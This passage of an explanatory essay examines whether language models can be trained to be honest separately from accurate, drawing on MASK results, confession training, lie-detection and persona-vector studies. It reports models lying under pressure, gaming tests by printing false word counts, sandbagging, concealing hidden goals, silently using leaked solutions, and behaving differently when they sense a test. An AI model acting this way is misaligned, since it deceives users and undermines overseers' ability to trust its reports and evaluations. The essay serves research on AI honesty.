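Accuracy here describes the model's beliefs, not its statements, so a model can lie and still count as accurate. In the fourth row, the model lies but happens to say something true, like the man who sends the police to the railway station.

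Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the well-known ones, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because smaller models gave inconsistent answers more often, and inconsistent answers can't count as lies. Even so, the results don't suggest that a model becomes honest by learning more.

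The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time, which is decent evidence that the benchmark detects something the model itself can identify as a lie.

Scores have since risen a lot. On a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished questions, Scale Labs' *MASK* gives an honesty score of 60% for a late 2024 version of GPT-4o, 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on. The two highest scores are about 96%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying on MASK. The honesty scores are higher than the rate at which models told the truth, because they count every response that isn't a lie. Evasions and cases where the model had no stable belief make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses.

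MASK also excludes confabulation by design. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so under these rules it would have had no belief about the date and could not have lied. R.T., who never wavered about her dorm room, would be rated honest. That rating would be correct, but a developer could raise a model's score to 100% without correcting any of its sincere errors.

### Two ways to make a model more honest

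Ren and colleagues tried two simple remedies on Llama 2, an older open model. One was an extra instruction to be honest and truthful, which raised the honesty score by 12.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8.8 points in the 13-billion-parameter version.

The other changed the model's hidden states. The researchers recorded the state for each training text x with an honest instruction (x⁺) and with a dishonest one (x⁻), and took the difference:

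v = state(x⁺) − state(x⁻)

They then trained a small add-on to the model so that its ordinary state moved towards

state(x) + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. Honesty rose by 6.6 points in the smaller model and 13.1 in the larger one. Neither remedy adds any facts, so these gains are evidence that honesty can rise without new knowledge. But both models still lied in many cases.

### Rewarding a confession

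OpenAI has tried leaving the answer alone and asking for a second text about it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities.
2. A message then asks the model for a confession. The model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
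3. Another grader scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. Each score affects only the text it belongs to. If the model cheated on a task and admits it, it keeps the reward for cheating and earns a second reward for the admission.

Ordinary training rewards honesty along with other aims, so a confident guess can score better than an admission of doubt. The model loses no reward by telling the truth in a confession.

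The model could still learn to fool the second grader. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests pays better. Now suppose the grader of the confession accepts a true admission with probability h and a false denial with probability d. Admitting the trick pays better whenever

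h > d

Even if false denials succeed half the time, the model does best by confessing as long as the grader accepts more than half of its true admissions. Barak and colleagues expect that acceptance rate to be high, because a model that rigged a test can show how it did so, and a grader can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a long answer for every fault.

They tested the argument with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. One letter opens with an 11-word line labeled "(12)". As training went on, the weak grader caught fewer of these failures in the answers. The same grader scored the confessions, yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

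This fits the argument well, but OpenAI's researchers did not train a comparison model on the same task without rewarding its confessions. A model that has learned a trick might also become better at describing it, so some of the improvement could have happened without that reward.

### Results for different kinds of misbehaviour

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks unlike those used in training, designed to provoke it into scheming, cheating, breaking instructions and hallucinating. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed. A model that misbehaved in 10% of cases and confessed in half of those would score 5%.

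Barak and colleagues looked more closely at how a somewhat improved version of the training changed the confessions. The model rarely accused itself when it had done nothing wrong, either before or after training. When it had done something wrong, training made it more likely to name an instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure.

Most tests showed this improvement. One exception was a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, in which the model believed that developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. It seemed to confess less after training, but most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the reason.

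Confessions can also miss faults that nobody thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals these, so Barak and colleagues recommend using both. When they asked what had influenced an answer, such as a hint in the question, the reasoning was often a better guide than the confession. But confessions work even when the model writes no reasoning.

### Why confessions miss confabulation

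Barak and colleagues found that the model was more likely to confess to intentional misbehaviour than to an error made in confusion. Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake.

A model can confess only what it has noticed. Patients who confabulate sincerely don't know that what they say is false, and R.T. would have sworn to seeing the news flash on television. If a model is 90% sure of a wrong answer, its most honest report is that it probably answered correctly, and a stronger reward for honesty would not change that report.

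Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 40 wrong, and has some internal sign of trouble for 25 of the wrong answers. If it were perfectly honest, it would flag those 25. A user who ignored the flagged answers would have 60 right and 15 wrong, or 80% accuracy instead of 60%. To flag the other 15, the model would have to get better at detecting its own errors.

Confession training might teach a model to admit that it invented many of its answers about unfamiliar subjects, which Cheang and colleagues' detectors caught well. But if the model had said that Obama was born in Chicago, it would probably confirm that answer in its confession, since the detectors found little sign of errors like that one.

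Barak and colleagues hope that a model can do better than an outside detector because, when it writes its confession, it can draw on the internal states that produced its answer. They have not tested whether models report more accurately on their own answers than on another model's. Ashuach and colleagues' probes did no better when they read a model's own states, which is a reason for caution.

### Whether such training teaches honesty

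A confession can improve without becoming more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and when OpenAI's researchers examined its failed confessions from that stage, they found none in which it had deliberately left something out. A researcher who worked on a similar study at Anthropic therefore suspects that the training mostly made the confessions more thorough. OpenAI's researchers accept that this may be true, but don't rule out that the confessions also became more honest. They used different grading instructions in the tests and in training, so the model can't simply have learned to satisfy one set of instructions.

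Anthropic's 2025 study, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, is a better test of honesty because its models did lie. In its five test settings, models said things they seemed to believe were false, sometimes because the researchers had trained them to lie about a particular subject. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Training on examples of a model truthfully reporting its own earlier deception raised it to 52%. Neither kind of training covered the subjects of the lies, so the honesty carried over to new subjects.

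The researchers also tried to create a channel reserved for honesty, like OpenAI's confessions. They had the model write inside special tags, trained it to use an unusual style there, and trained it to lie outside the tags while telling the truth inside them. None of this worked better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking it to use the tags. This suggests that the honest examples matter more than the separate channel, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's method, which used more reinforcement learning on a stronger model.

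Honesty training seems to need cases in which the model would otherwise have lied. If a model already says that elephants are larger than mice, training it to say so won't make it more honest about anything else. *Teaching LLMs to Self-Report Their Hidden Objectives* (Li et al., 2025) supports this. In the main experiment, they trained a model to give false answers half the time and then to report truthfully on what it had done. Models trained this way more readily admitted to hidden goals in other tasks. When they trained only the truthful reports in a further experiment, the benefit almost disappeared. The model had already been reporting truthfully in that setting before training, so it had no dishonest habit there to correct.

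This complicates training a model not to confabulate. To use the same method, developers would need examples in which the model has some sign that it is inventing an answer and gives it anyway. Examples without such a sign would only teach the model different answers.

### When a model trained to lie isn't lying

Most experiments of this kind use models that researchers have deliberately trained to say false things, but such a model might come to believe them. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that many of these models had never passed a check for whether they believed their false statements, which makes earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret.

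The blog post on the same study, also called *Did you lie?*, gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead sincerely believe that the sky is green, or produce the sentence as a reflex. The researchers examined seven families of publicly available models built to misbehave, and for most they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then built 13 of their own and verified the hidden beliefs.

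The problem affects some of Anthropic's results more than others. If a model stops lying about a subject after general honesty training, it must have retained the truth, because the training didn't supply it. If it keeps saying false things, it may still be lying or it may have lost the true belief. Some of the remaining 35% of answers could therefore be sincere errors.

Anthropic's study also found that models trained to lie could still identify their own lies when asked separately, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88. Cheang and colleagues' detectors did much worse on false answers that drew on real associations. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but one would expect a gap in this direction, because a model that lies has the truth available for comparison, while one that confabulates doesn't.

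### Training a model on falsehoods

If honesty and accuracy are separate, teaching a model wrong answers should make it less accurate without making it dishonest. Africa and Pfau (2026) tested this in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are* by asking Qwen 2.5 32B to work out the gender of bloggers from their writing, choose one answer and argue for it. It was wrong on 29% of 400 posts, sometimes after citing evidence for the other answer.

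Africa and Pfau trained some copies of the model on the arguments that had reached the right answer and others on the arguments that had reached the wrong one. In another version, they kept the reasoning from correct responses and reversed only the final answer. They then looked for dishonesty in unrelated contexts, including questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors.

Training on false answers had almost the same effect as training on true ones. Each made the models about 14 percentage points less likely to adopt the government's framing on the censorship questions. The result held for a second model, Gemma 3 27B.

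The model may not have known that its answers were false, in which case it merely learned some mistakes. So the researchers selected 34 responses that argued persuasively for the wrong gender and used a probe to identify the correct gender from the model's hidden states, which it did 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on these responses made the model slightly more likely to adopt the government's framing of censored subjects but did not change its results on MASK. Telling the model during training that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect.

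This suggests that ordinary mistakes in training data don't make a model dishonest, which is encouraging for training honesty separately from accuracy. But the test was narrow. A wrong guess about a blogger's gender is an odd kind of falsehood, and 34 examples may be too few to change a model's behavior. Training on other narrow tasks has had much broader effects. In research on what Betley and colleagues (2025) call emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

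### Honesty from one release to the next

Developers retrain and replace their models every few months, so comparing scores across releases gives a rough idea of whether honesty lasts. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% on the MASK honesty benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1%, both below the best earlier result. The score rose again to 95.4% with Claude Mythos Preview.

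It then fell again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports results that point in several directions:

| What Anthropic measured | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | Lower than other Claude models since Mythos Preview |
| Misreporting files or messages in the conversation | Much less often than earlier models |
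| Claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't | Less often than earlier models |
| Right answers minus wrong ones on AA-Omniscience | 57 per 100 questions, about the same as Mythos 5 |
| Abstaining on AA-Omniscience | Less often than Mythos 5 |

Honesty under pressure fell while the net score for factual answers barely changed, so honesty can also get worse without much change in accuracy. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the drop. When the instructions told the model to claim that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids, it identified the claim as false in its reasoning, classed it as "low-harm", and wrote it anyway.

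MASK scores therefore depend partly on how readily a model follows instructions. Someone who writes a hoax for a client may not be trying to fool the client, although readers could still believe it. A drop in a model's MASK score is a poor guide to how often it deceives the person it is talking to, and that kind of deception seems to have become rarer in some respects.

Another of Anthropic's tests, which comes closer to source monitoring, gave the model programming tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A better memory for sources would not have helped, because the source was visible in the files and the model didn't mention it.

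These comparisons are between whole models, and much else changed from one to the next, so they can't show whether later training lowered honesty, or which training did. But they don't support the idea that a developer can train a model to be honest once and expect it to stay honest.

### The honest speaker as a character

A deeper reason for this instability may be that a pretrained model can continue text by many kinds of speaker, including experts, novelists and swindlers. Post-training makes it produce a helpful assistant by default. On this account, honesty is a trait of the assistant character, not of the model that generates it, and other instructions can bring out a different character with the same knowledge. Consistent with this, GPT-4o in Ren and colleagues' experiment often made false statements while playing a role and corrected them once the researchers had taken it out of the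 role.

On this account, honesty would be easy to change without changing what the model knows, because changing the character would be enough. But it would be hard to change honesty without also changing other traits, because traits in a character tend to come together. A model that learns to be more candid might also become blunter, or less willing to guess at answers it would have got right.

Research on persona vectors tests whether honesty can be trained separately from accuracy. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find the vector for a trait, they averaged a model's hidden states while it displayed the trait, then subtracted the average from when it avoided the trait. Adding the vector to the hidden states strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The traits they studied included hallucination, evil and sycophancy.

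*Steering at the Source* (2026) uses the same three traits and defines hallucination as fabricating details "to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative" when uncertain. This definition fits the bluffing student that Kalai and colleagues had in mind, but not R.T., who was neither uncertain nor trying to impress anybody. Weakening the trait could make a model less likely to bluff, but it would not give the model Kalai's birthday or any sign that Obama wasn't born in Chicago.

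Chen and colleagues found that training meant to bring out one trait often strengthened others, and that training on flawed mathematics could make a model more evil as well as less accurate. This makes it harder to adjust honesty alone, and it seems to conflict with Africa and Pfau's finding that false answers did not spread into dishonesty. The kind of error may matter. A plainly bad answer to a mathematics problem might suggest a careless or malicious author, while a wrong guess about a blogger's gender suggests little about whoever made it.

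Steering could also lower a model's score on a general knowledge test when Chen and colleagues subtracted a vector while the model was answering. They got better results by adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards. Adding it reduced the pressure on the weights to encode the unwanted trait, which kept the trait down with little loss of ability. Their experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the loss may differ in larger ones.

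A model may also behave like a different character when it detects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results from an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of how the model would have behaved had it not done so, so it is hard to know how much of the honesty that developers measure will remain with ordinary users.
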